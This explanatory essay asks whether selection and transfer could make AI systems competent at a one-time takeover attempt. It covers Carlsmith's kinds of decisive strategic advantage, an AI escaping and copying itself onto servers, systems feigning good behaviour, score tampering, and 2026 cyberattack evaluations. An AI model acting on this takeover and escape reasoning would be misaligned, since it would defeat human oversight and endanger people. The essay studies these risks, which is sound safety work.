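# Can selection make AI systems competent at a takeover attempt that happens only once?

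## The question and the argument it comes from

In an AI takeover, AI systems take lasting control of the world away from humanity. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, describes it in *Without specific countermeasures* as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". No takeover has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one could. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system would ever want to take over. A less familiar question is whether a system that tried would be competent at it.

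Selection may not make AI systems competent at a one-time takeover attempt, because they mostly get good at things through repetition. A developer runs a model on a task many thousands of times, scores the results, and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Developers can't repeat and score real takeovers this way, and after a successful one there would be no next round of training to apply what was learned.

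The general name for this kind of improvement is selection, a process that keeps or copies the better-performing variants more than the rest, so that their traits spread. Adjusting a single model is not the same as breeding from a population, but both work only if an outcome occurs and something then changes because of it.

### Why skills might converge when values do not

The question grew out of an argument about values by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone, and one item contrasts beliefs with values. Questions about what the world is like, and about which action leads to which result, have more or less one set of right answers. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training then makes the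 belief a little less false. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Training doesn't correct wrong values in this way. A system that aims only to compute digits of pi can predict the economy as accurately as one that aims at human welfare, so training for accurate prediction doesn't change the aim.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, turned the contrast into a forecast in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He compares good reasoning to an attractor, a state that a process reaches from many different starting points, because many kinds of training task teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Systems with very different training should therefore end up with much the same abilities. In his description, what a system uses those abilities for is a free parameter. He gives the example of a fictional team, OpenMind, that trains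 a system in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let designated operators remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. This goes well until the system starts to reason competently far outside its training. Its acceptance of shutdown does not carry over along with its reasoning.

The essay's most important claim about skill comes almost in passing. Soares expects some system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off. If that is a fair comparison, a system would not need to practise takeovers. But Soares gives little support for his claim. He answers the objection that a state with a slightly weaker AI would hold any one system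 in check with a single case, the sudden lead of humans over other animals, and then says that he is summarising his view and not arguing for it.

Critics have mostly attacked the half about values. They argue that developers choose the training signal, so penalising cruelty should correct it just as penalising bad arithmetic corrects bad arithmetic. The usual reply is that the signal depends only on behaviour, so a system that behaves well because it expects to benefit scores as highly as one with the intended goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* similarly argues that general ability lowers the loss, the error figure that training reduces, while alignment does not.

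Experiments at OpenAI have had mixed results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended to domains outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a different method, in which a model learns from "aligned documents" partway through its development. The documents made a difference on tests close to the training material, but on more realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same as one that had learned from misaligned documents.

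So values may be less free to vary than Soares supposed, at least with some methods. Either way, the question remains whether a system that attempts a takeover would be able to carry it out. The argument from convergence gives a reason to think it would, because on that argument enough ordinary training produces general skill at forming true beliefs and workable plans, including plans for a takeover.

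### Rare feedback, and how selection might add it up

That reasoning depends on feedback, which arrives within seconds in coding and mathematics but can take years in strategy. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that others can evaluate a piece of software or a bridge design on its own merits, but nobody can assess the strategy of a company or a country with confidence until someone has implemented it. They add that current training methods are much better suited to goals that trainers can grade. They also doubt, for separate reasons, that greater intelligence helps much with long-range planning.

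Suppose one way of running year-long projects succeeds 60% of the time and the standard way succeeds 50% of the time. Telling these rates apart by ordinary statistical standards requires around 200 outcomes, so an agent that runs one project at a time would need about 200 years.

A thousand agents in parallel would produce enough outcomes in the first year, and none of them would have to understand the result. If whoever runs the agents keeps and copies the successful ones, the better method spreads anyway. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models the mechanism with two lineages of AI systems whose behaviours, $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$, never change. If $q$ is the new lineage's share of the population, average behaviour is

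$$q\,p_{\text{new}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{old}}$$

and it moves only because $q$ moves. With the success rates above, and copying in proportion to success, the odds in favour of the better method grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each round. A method that starts with 10% of the agents has about 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty. This is how selection could turn rare, late feedback into skill at long tasks, even where no single agent gets enough of it to learn from.

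Short-term training might also produce long-term skills. A reply to Barak and Edelman, posted under the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describes a hypothetical system that writes code for a business and learns how servers work and how users behave entirely from quick feedback. If such systems start tampering with their short-term scores, their trainers have a reason to score them over longer periods, and the same could happen across a whole economy at once.

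### What selection needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* starts from three principles that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring take after their parents in this respect. Philosophers have since found awkward cases (two variants may leave equal numbers of offspring while one breeds twice as fast), but most later versions keep variation, inheritance, and outcomes that affect who stays. Repetition also matters. Long-legged wolves can catch more prey and leave more long-legged cubs in a single generation, but a light-sensitive patch takes a great many rounds of selection to become an eye.

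AI systems do not meet these conditions automatically. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce. The one that needs the fewest resources is copying the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers set by training. These copies can multiply, but they are exact, so they do not vary and cannot evolve. Hintze also built small models, the first with about 1.2 million parameters, that write out a "genome", a program that trains the next model, with occasional copying errors. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the rest was fatal. When Hintze added text that the computer copies but never runs, one model survived with a harmless misspelling in that text. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children, which shows that the variation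 was heritable.

A million copies of one commercial model are therefore not a million variants. The agents in the arithmetic above have to differ, perhaps through separate training, different instructions or accumulated memory, and the copying has to preserve the differences that made some of them succeed.

Selection also needs trials, which are occasions when a trait affects the outcome and the outcome affects which variants stay. An event that each individual meets only once can still provide many trials across a population and its ancestors. A chick hatches once, with no practice, but it does it well because all its ancestors hatched and the birds that failed left no descendants. A fire in the only henhouse on a farm is different because the whole flock meets it once, and no earlier fire has selected hens for how well they get out. A hen may still escape because she is quick to run from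 foxes, but that ability would come from earlier selection by foxes.

A takeover looks more like the fire. It is a one-shot event if it happens at most once for the whole population, because success ends the series. An advantage of 1.2 per round is worth nothing when no round follows. (Failed attempts can recur, and whether anyone learns from them is a separate matter.)

### What counts as one attempt

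How far this applies depends on what one counts as a single event. A takeover attempt is an act by one or more AI systems meant to take lasting control from humanity. A system or group of systems has a decisive strategic advantage if it would succeed in taking over if it tried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds:

- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
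- Coordinated: a set of agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlated: humanity would lose control if some set of agents all sought power within a fairly short period, even with no coordination between them.
- Long-term correlated: the same, but over a fairly long period.

Carlsmith roughly treats AI instances as one agent when they come from the same lineage and work towards the same outcome for the world. Ten thousand copies of a model with one shared goal are therefore one agent, and their joint bid for power is one attempt. A coordinated group of separate agents also makes a single attempt, and because its members win or lose together, the result does little to separate the better ones from the worse.

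It is harder to say how many trials correlated power-seeking involves. A war or natural disaster might give many systems the same opening at once, and each would then make its own attempt. But if they all act within days, no developer has time to train new systems on the results of the earliest attempts, so the episode is close to a single trial. In Carlsmith's example of uncoordinated power-seeking, one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another agent later does something similar elsewhere. If six months separate the two, people have time to respond and to train new models, and systems that got partway may leave successors. The objection that a takeover happens only once is weakest when attempts are spread out like this.

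Carlsmith thinks humanity can try to rule out a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. Coordinated advantages seem to him harder to avoid, and short-term correlated ones harder still. On his assessment, the slow kind, which at least gives warning, is easier to prevent than the short-term correlated kind.

A system with a decisive strategic advantage is competent enough by definition, so doubts about one-shot competence are doubts about whether any system would reach that position without trials, and whether it could tell that it had. The boundary between having and lacking this advantage is blurry because, as Carlsmith notes, any attempt has some probability of success, and successive systems may each have a better chance than the one before.

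### Humanity's first try and the AI's

Most writing on this subject is about humanity's first attempt to align AI, that is, to give it goals that are safe for people, and not about an AI's first attempt at takeover. Yudkowsky calls humanity's attempt the "first critical try." It is critical because failure cannot be undone. Carlsmith ties it to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, since from then on human safety depends on what those systems choose to do and no longer on what they are able to do. People might not notice that moment when it comes. He also points out that humans sometimes get hard things right the first time. The Moon landing worked because engineers could learn enough beforehand in lower-stakes situations, and the worry about AI is that such situations may not teach developers enough.

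If an AI system attempts a takeover and fails, people will probably shut it down or retrain it. The system therefore faces a version of the developers' problem, because nothing it has practised on was a real takeover attempt. Yudkowsky observes that nobody can put a system through a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology, or give it a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's AI chips. He concludes that a system able to do such things must have abilities that reach far beyond its training. The same observation could also lead one to conclude that the system might not have those abilities.

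An AI may be able to choose when to make its first try, whereas developers may not know when theirs has come. But waiting is risky for the AI. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) is one of the few texts about the AI's first try. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with human-level ability in all areas. The text describes a world with several such systems, in which each has reason to act before rivals with different values do, possibly before it can judge its own abilities well. An attempt that fails for this reason could still be a disaster, and the possible outcomes listed in the text range from a useful alarm to a lifeless Earth.

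There are four main positions on whether an AI system could be competent at a first takeover attempt. The first is that selection cannot produce skill at an event that has had no earlier trials, however many agents there are. The second is that it does not have to, because developers have selected for skill at planning, persuasion or hacking on other tasks, and that skill carries over. The third is that failed and partial attempts will supply the missing trials, as long as they leave a record that later systems can learn from. The fourth is that the typical system's competence hardly matters, because only the most capable one needs to succeed.

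## The case that selection cannot reach an event that happens once

Suppose some AI systems have a trait that would help them take over but doesn't affect anything else they do. Before any takeover attempt, these systems score the same as the others, so developers have no reason to keep or copy them more often. If an attempt succeeds, the winners may well have had the trait, but there is no later attempt in which their successors could use it. Selection therefore never spreads the trait because it helps with a takeover.

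In the earlier arithmetic with two lineages, each round multiplied the better method's odds by 1.2. A lineage that is better only at takeovers is no better at everyday work, so its factor is 1. If it starts with 10% of the population, its share stays at 10% on average, however many rounds pass. In practice it would probably shrink, because keeping an unused skill tends to make a lineage slightly less successful. If that lowers its odds by 1% per round, its share falls from 10% to about 4% in a hundred rounds. Similarly, several species of cave fish have lost their sight over many generations in the dark, where good eyes no longer helped them leave more offspring.

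This argument is hard to dispute for a trait that matters only in a takeover, but there may be few such traits. Lying, hacking and planning are useful for other things, and skill at them may carry over to a takeover. So the case against one-shot competence also has to claim that a successful takeover depends on something beyond these separate skills. That could be judging when to act, or running many secret operations at once when the discovery of any one could expose the rest.

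Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) lends this claim some support, although its subject is humanity's single chance at safe artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a large project allows many tries because its parts do. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but they get only one try at the company. An army can lose a battle and carry on, but a country that loses a war for its survival can't fight it again. By the same reasoning, a system could practise writing malware or persuading people a million times without ever practising a takeover.

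One of the essay's examples is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics thoroughly, and had years to plan. The probe flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

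In a comment under the essay, a former aerospace engineer gives rough figures for cubesats, very small satellites that often begin as university projects. Of those launched up to about 2009, around half never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. He attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to parts that had already flown, which means builders improved mainly where they were no longer making a first attempt.

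The comparison with space missions may understate an AI system's chances, because the system could look for an easier plan, whereas NASA had to get to Mars. It may also overstate them, because nobody was trying to stop the probe.

### How little one outcome teaches

Suppose a takeover attempt fails, and developers or other AI systems are free to learn from it. If all they get is the verdict, they learn very little. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. If an attempt has probability $p$ of success, its result carries on average

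$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is never more than 1 bit, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. With a 10% chance of success it is about 0.47 bits, and with a 1% chance about 0.08.

Those averages combine two very different amounts of information. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, a failure provides only 0.15 bits, because failure was the likely outcome. A success provides 3.3 bits, but after a successful takeover there is no next attempt to use them in.

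A takeover plan might involve a thousand yes-or-no choices, such as whether to copy itself to a particular server or approach a particular official. Picking out one plan from all the combinations takes 1,000 bits of information. At 0.47 bits per attempt, that requires more than 2,100 attempts, even for a learner that uses every bit. Failure also doesn't show which choices were wrong, since a plan with one fatal mistake fails just as a plan with nine hundred does.

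These figures overstate the difficulty for a learner that starts with some knowledge or sees more than whether an attempt succeeded. Most possible plans are absurd, and a capable planner would never consider them. Investigators identified a probable cause for the loss of Mars Observer even though NASA never recovered the spacecraft. But the simplest form of selection, in which a developer keeps whatever succeeded and discards the rest, uses only whether each attempt succeeded.

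Barak and Edelman describe a related difficulty in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by adjusting it according to the rewards its actions receive. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward, and so of learning anything useful, then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If the chance of a dead end is 1% at each step, about 37% of runs get through a hundred steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through a thousand.

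AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could cope with long games because each position allows few legal moves and a program can go back to an earlier position and try something else. Nobody can return a government to an earlier state. Trainers can reduce the problem by rewarding partial progress, provided they know what progress looks like. This is fairly obvious for some parts of a takeover, such as gaining money or access to computers, but much less so for a choice such as whether to act this year or next.

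### Once per individual, many times per population

A chick hatches only once, over about a day, but evolution has given it two features for doing so. It breaks the shell with its egg tooth, a small hard point on the beak that it loses soon afterwards. An enlarged muscle at the back of its neck drives the beak against the shell and then shrinks.

Most Pacific salmon breed once. After years at sea, they return to the river where they hatched, spawn and die. A female has to choose a patch of gravel, dig a nest and lay her eggs without practice or a later season to try again. She can do this for the same reason the chick can. In a river where 100,000 fish spawn each year, there are 100 million attempts in a thousand years, and the fish that spawned well left more young.

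The salmon example shows a gap in the argument at the start of this section. Skill at digging a nest has no effect on whether a salmon survives until it spawns, just as skill at takeovers has no effect on whether developers keep a model before it attempts one. The salmon's skill evolves anyway, because salmon that dig better nests leave more descendants. The sceptic's argument therefore requires both that the skill makes no difference before the event and that there is no later generation of attempts for success to shape.

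A takeover differs from spawning because every salmon comes from an unbroken line of fish that spawned successfully, while no AI system comes from a system that took over. Developers kept earlier systems for being good at coding, conversation and other things that customers pay for.

If many systems try and fail, later ones may descend from those that got furthest, which would bring takeovers closer to the salmon's case. But the only systems left to copy would be ones that failed, whereas salmon descend from ancestors that succeeded. Selection would then favour whatever makes a failure survivable, such as giving up early or avoiding notice. Some of these traits would help in a real attempt, but a habit of giving up early might make a system quit on the one occasion when it could win.

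The first takeover attempt is more like the henhouse fire or, on a far larger scale, the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. About three quarters of species died out. Small bodies and flexible diets seem to have helped the survivors, and selection had already favoured these traits in some animals under other conditions. Even this comparison makes the AI's task look a little easier than it is, because the animals only had to survive the event, while a system that wants to take over has to make it happen.

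### Strategies that nobody can grade in advance

Barak and Edelman raise a similar doubt for a different reason in their 2022 essay. They argue that an AI system able to pursue goals over years would not have a large advantage in doing so. They assume for the sake of argument that someone builds such a system, and they accept that AI will become far better than people at many kinds of work.

They call a goal long-term if it needs planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of people or systems involved. Winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are all short-term in this sense. Others can grade such work on its own merits, whereas a long-term strategy gets its test only in use, when it is too late to choose another for the same situation. (A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers have ways to test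 a design before anyone builds it.)

Barak and Edelman point out that in a battle between AI and humanity, humans will have AI too, including systems that find security holes, write code and design drugs without any long-term goals of their own. People who imagine such a battle often leave this out and picture humans as they are now. Barak and Edelman propose comparing two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The second firm wins easily only if the AI chief executive is much better at strategy, because both firms have the same help with everything else.

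Greater powers of analysis would probably give a planner little advantage over long periods, because complicated systems become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days. Further ahead, small errors in the starting data grow until the best model does no better than the seasonal average. The same seems to happen in economic forecasting. If politics and business also behave like this, a planner with far greater powers of analysis would beat a human by a lot over weeks, by less over a year, and hardly at all over a decade. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves would then fail early in the series.

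The difficulty of predicting the distant future may not protect anyone from a takeover, because a planner can influence the future without predicting it. Nobody can forecast the rainfall in a given week ten years from now, but a town can still build a reservoir. An AI system could likewise gather money, computers and allies, which would be useful in almost any future, and revise the rest of its plan as it went along. Human planners can also see that money and allies are useful, so this gives the AI no special edge in strategy, but chaos need not stop it. A takeover might also be quick, and the argument from chaos, which is strongest against a plan that takes ten years, has very little force against one that takes a week. The argument from selection applies equally to both plans, since neither has been tried.

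Commenters on the essay raised two other objections. One is that it draws the line between short-term and long-term work in the wrong place. Science includes long programmes whose value stays unclear for years, such as Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which produced a proof only when Grigori Perelman completed it, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter. The other objection is that diminishing returns are a general tendency, and an AI needs only one exception, a strategy that people can't match.

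Part of the essay is now out of date. It said in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. In 2026 developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train models for coding and other work on computers, and the best models finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. This doesn't refute the essay, which expects AI to have a "sweet spot" at moderate lengths of time and never gives a number for where it ends. A day of programming is still far from a strategy that takes years and depends on how thousands of people react. But AI can now plan and act over longer periods than it could in 2022, and nobody knows how long those periods will become.

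Progress has also made the two sides in the imagined contest harder to separate. Barak and Edelman assumed that humans would have helpers and that designers could ensure these helpers had only short-term goals. The same commercial model may now answer a single question for one customer and spend hours on a project for another. If the systems that guard a network are copies of the system that attacks it, humans may not be able to count on their help.

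The essay also gives a reason to expect little learning during the attempt. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while the essay expected future models to train on about a trillion. The worker would need about 500,000 years to read that much, though the essay says 5 million. The essay infers that many of a model's basic abilities will be set during training, before anyone puts it to work. If that is right, a system that begins a takeover without strategic skill is unlikely to acquire it during the attempt. Models can take in new facts and adapt their plans as they work, so the inference is stronger for basic abilities than for knowledge of the situation.

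### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that strategy depends less on raw intelligence than engineering or medicine does. As evidence, they reproduce figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that give the average scores of Swedish men in various occupations on the army's cognitive test for recruits.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
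|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

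The head of a large Swedish company scores, on average, higher than about 80% of men, and a doctor scores higher than about 88%. If processing information quickly and accurately were the key to leadership, the authors argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They do not, even though large companies pay their chief executives three times what doctors earn and could presumably attract cleverer people if it were worth it.

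The table shows that a person can reach the top of business or politics without an extreme score. It is much weaker evidence that higher scores would not help, because it records who got the job, not how well they did it. Medical schools also choose students largely by their grades, while voters and company boards look for other things, and some people with very high scores would rather be doctors than mayors. Among the chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Larger companies presumably need more long-range planning, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence stopped mattering as the planning got longer.

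Extending any pattern among Swedish men to AI is also risky. The men differ by a few points on a test, while an AI system might run a thousand copies of itself, read every document in a company and work through the night. The scores contain no information about how much such advantages would help with strategy. The qualities that impress boards and voters may also matter less, because nobody appoints the leader of a takeover.

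### Defenders get only one try as well

Whether a system is competent enough to take over also depends on its opponents, who have never defended the world against a real takeover attempt. Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about these defenders. Its main historical example is France, which began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. They relied on their experience of the First World War and set aside war games that suggested problems. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly enough to win, and France had no chance to use what it had learned.

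A reader makes the obvious reply in the comments. Germany's attack was a first try as well, and it worked. In a war each side gets one attempt, and a side can win with a bad plan if its enemy's plan is worse. This is an important difference from space travel, where the engineering has to be good enough in absolute terms. (Another reader points out that the forts did roughly what their builders intended, which was to push the main battle into Belgium. France lost because it lost that battle, so the example still works.)

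A plan's chance of success depends on the defenders as well as on the attacker's skill. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and the attacker has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake at each. If every mistake is fatal, the plan works about 12% of the time. If the defenders overlook half of the mistakes, or are too slow to exploit them, an equally skilled attacker succeeds about 36% of the time.

Having only one round also helps the weaker side. A player who wins 60% of single games will win about 68% of best-of-five matches. A single contest is therefore more dangerous for humanity than a long series if humanity is stronger at first, but gives it a better chance if the AI is stronger. The effect is modest when one side is far ahead, since a player who wins 90% of single games is still a heavy favourite in one game.

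One commenter compares a superintelligent AI's first takeover attempt to a game of chess against a baby, which nobody would lose for lack of practice. Another answers that chess is a poor comparison because a player can test moves on a computer in advance, whereas nobody has an accurate simulation of human society. The first AI to attempt a takeover would have no data on how people respond to one and would be unlikely to predict their reactions perfectly. Both commenters can be right, because an AI far more capable than humans would not need to rehearse, but the first one to try may not be that capable.

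On the first try, an attacker has to get every essential step right, while defenders may need to block only one. But the attacker can choose when to act. A takeover attempt could also fail and still be catastrophic for people. A comment on the essay describes a system that kills humanity with an engineered virus and then fails to keep itself running. That would take far less competence than taking control and keeping it, so a lack of practice at the harder task would not protect people from the easier one.

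## The case that skill selected on other tasks carries over

Selection for one task can produce skill at another, as when a hen escapes a burning henhouse because her ancestors had to outrun foxes. People who think this applies to AI takeovers can accept that nobody selects AI systems for success at them. They argue that a takeover attempt would consist mostly of planning, persuasion, research and security work, and that developers already select for all of these because customers pay for them. If skill at these tasks carries over to a takeover attempt, a system could be competent at its first one.

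Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training or selection on another. Hardly anyone doubts that some transfer happens, but people disagree about how much there is and whether it extends to the parts of a takeover that don't resemble ordinary work.

### Selecting for one skill and getting another

Breeders of dairy cows spent decades choosing animals for their milk yield, and over the same period the cows became less fertile. Some of the genes that raise milk yield also lower fertility, so selection for one trait changed the other. Quantitative genetics, the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, has a formula for this correlated response. If breeders select on trait X, the average of trait Y changes in one round by

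$$R_Y = i \times h_X \times h_Y \times r \times \sigma_Y$$

- $i$ is the intensity of selection: how far the animals that breeders keep are above the average in X, in standard deviations.
- $h_X$ is the square root of the heritability of X, which is the share of the variation in X that parents reliably pass on.
- $h_Y$ is the same for Y.
- $r$ is the correlation between the inherited parts of X and Y. It is 1 if they always go together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if more of one tends to mean less of the other.
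- $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of Y.

Suppose a developer tests many variants of an AI system on programming and copies the best fifth. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top fifth gives $i = 1.4$. Copying a model is nearly exact, so both values of $h$ are about 1. Suppose also that programming skill has a correlation of 0.3 with some untested skill that would help in a takeover. One round of selection then raises the average level of the untested skill by 1.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average new system ahead of about 66% of the old ones.

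The sceptic's case in the last section corresponds to $r = 0$, where the untested skill gains nothing. With any positive correlation, the untested skill improves, even if nobody intends or notices it.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure and nobody could without a way to score takeovers. The assumption about inheritance is also generous, because test scores are partly luck, which even an exact copy does not inherit. If luck accounts for half of the variation in programming scores, $h_X$ falls to 0.71 and the gain to 0.30.

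The formula also describes a population, whereas developers mostly adjust a single model. An adjustment that makes the model better at programming may make it better or worse at planning, so the size and sign of the correlation matter here too. Newer language models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, which is some evidence that the correlation is positive. That evidence is weakened by the fact that developers also gave the newer models more data and computing power and trained them on more kinds of task.

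### Why the gains may shrink

Selection uses up the variation it works on, so gains of 0.42 standard deviations per round would add up to 4.2 over ten rounds only if the developer kept replacing that variation. If a developer only copies existing variants, keeping the best fifth twice is the same as keeping the best 4% of the original population, and a third round leaves the best 0.8%. The table compares this developer with one who restores the full range of variation after every round.

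| Rounds | Share of the original variants left, if only copying | Total gain in the untested skill, if only copying | Total gain, if variation is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.97 | 1.68 |

Real developers fall somewhere between the two columns. They produce new variation whenever they train a model with different data or methods, but they can't count on it being as useful as the old variation.

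The correlation can also weaken as the population improves. After one round of selection in the example, every remaining system is good at programming, and among these systems the correlation between programming and the untested skill drops from 0.3 to about 0.15. Similarly, height helps a great deal in basketball among the general population, but it is a poor guide to who is best on a professional team, where nearly everyone is tall.

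New variation can repair that kind of weakening. It can't help if the two skills stop going together at high levels, or start to conflict. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a conflict of this sort in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models to please an imitation of a rater. At first the original rater's scores rose as well. With further training the imitation's scores kept rising while the original's fell, because the models had learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes. (The original rater was itself a model, which stood in for people.)

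In most of the tasks that developers use to train AI systems, a mistake does little harm. If a program doesn't run, the system gets an error message and tries again. This favours systems that try things quickly and fix what breaks, which works well for writing software but badly for tasks where a mistake can't be fixed. Success at everyday tasks could therefore be negatively correlated with the caution that a takeover might require, even if it is highly correlated with technical skill.

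### Quick feedback and long plans

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would have a large advantage in strategy, mainly because the distant future is unpredictable. They add that long plans give little feedback for training. The reply under their essay, about a system that writes code for a business, assumes that the system understands long-term planning no better than a human does. It argues that the system could still use skills learned from quick feedback to pursue a long-term goal. Someone then asked how a system trained only on short time scales could gain a practical understanding of long-term planning. The answer was that language models already do something like this. Their basic training is to predict the next word, which gives feedback almost at once, yet they learn a fair amount about how wars, careers and companies develop over years.

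Predicting text can teach a system about long-term processes because the text records their outcomes. For example, knowing why companies fail helps predict the next sentence in a history of a failed company. The system can learn this without running a company for ten years, because other people have done so and written about it. Another participant in the debate extends the point to systems that learn by acting, arguing that even one that learns only from fifteen-minute episodes has some reason to understand slower processes, because they affect what happens in those fifteen minutes.

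Barak responded that companies would give their AI systems concrete aims, such as a faster website or more satisfied users, and would have separate systems write, test and approve the code. No system would need to understand the whole business. His critic agreed that companies would probably divide the work among systems that check each other, but was unsure how well people could oversee systems that knew far more than they did. Another commenter asked why a single system should know about code, servers and users. The critic replied that many tasks need all of these and that language models already combined them. Developments since 2022 support this reply, because the leading commercial models are general. Companies may still divide the work between several copies of a model with different instructions, but each copy has the same broad knowledge.

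This is good evidence that models can gain knowledge of long-term processes without long-term trials. It is weaker evidence that they can act on it. A person who has read a hundred biographies of generals knows a lot about campaigns and might still lose the first one. (Whether good judgement on many questions carries over to a unique one is a related matter, and forecasting tournaments provide some data on it.)

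Skill can also fail to carry over when an opponent looks for situations that training did not cover. KataGo is a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to find KataGo's weaknesses (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to amateurs. It won mainly by building a kind of circular formation that KataGo misjudged. Human experts then learned the method and used it against KataGo.

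KataGo had played millions of games, but hardly any against opponents who played like this. An AI system attempting a takeover would also have opponents, and some of them would be looking for its blind spots. They would have less time than Wang and Gleave's program, which could play an unchanging version of KataGo repeatedly. Defenders' AI systems could have the same weakness.

### What tests in 2026 found

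Three sets of results from 2026 bear on how well AI systems handle tasks that are long or unfamiliar.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network on which a model has to complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts.

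If all the steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, three successes in ten attempts would mean a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and six in ten about 98.4%. Even at 98.4% per step, a much longer plan of 320 steps would succeed only about 0.6% of the time. The real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often recover from an error, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly small failure rates compound.

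These were ten first attempts in the sense that each started afresh, with no memory of the others, but they were otherwise well short of a real first attempt. The network had no active defenders, actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty, and the model could retry failed steps. Its developers had also trained it for programming and similar technical work, so only the details of the exercise were new to it. The results are strong evidence that skill carries over to a long technical task, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when defenders respond.

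METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures reliability more directly. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, this was about 12 hours. Its 80% time horizon was only a little over an hour.

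METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily with each doubling of task length. If that curve kept its shape at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, since a few unclear or faulty tasks would lower even a perfect system's score. Still, a headline horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that anyone could trust the model with one important 12-hour task.

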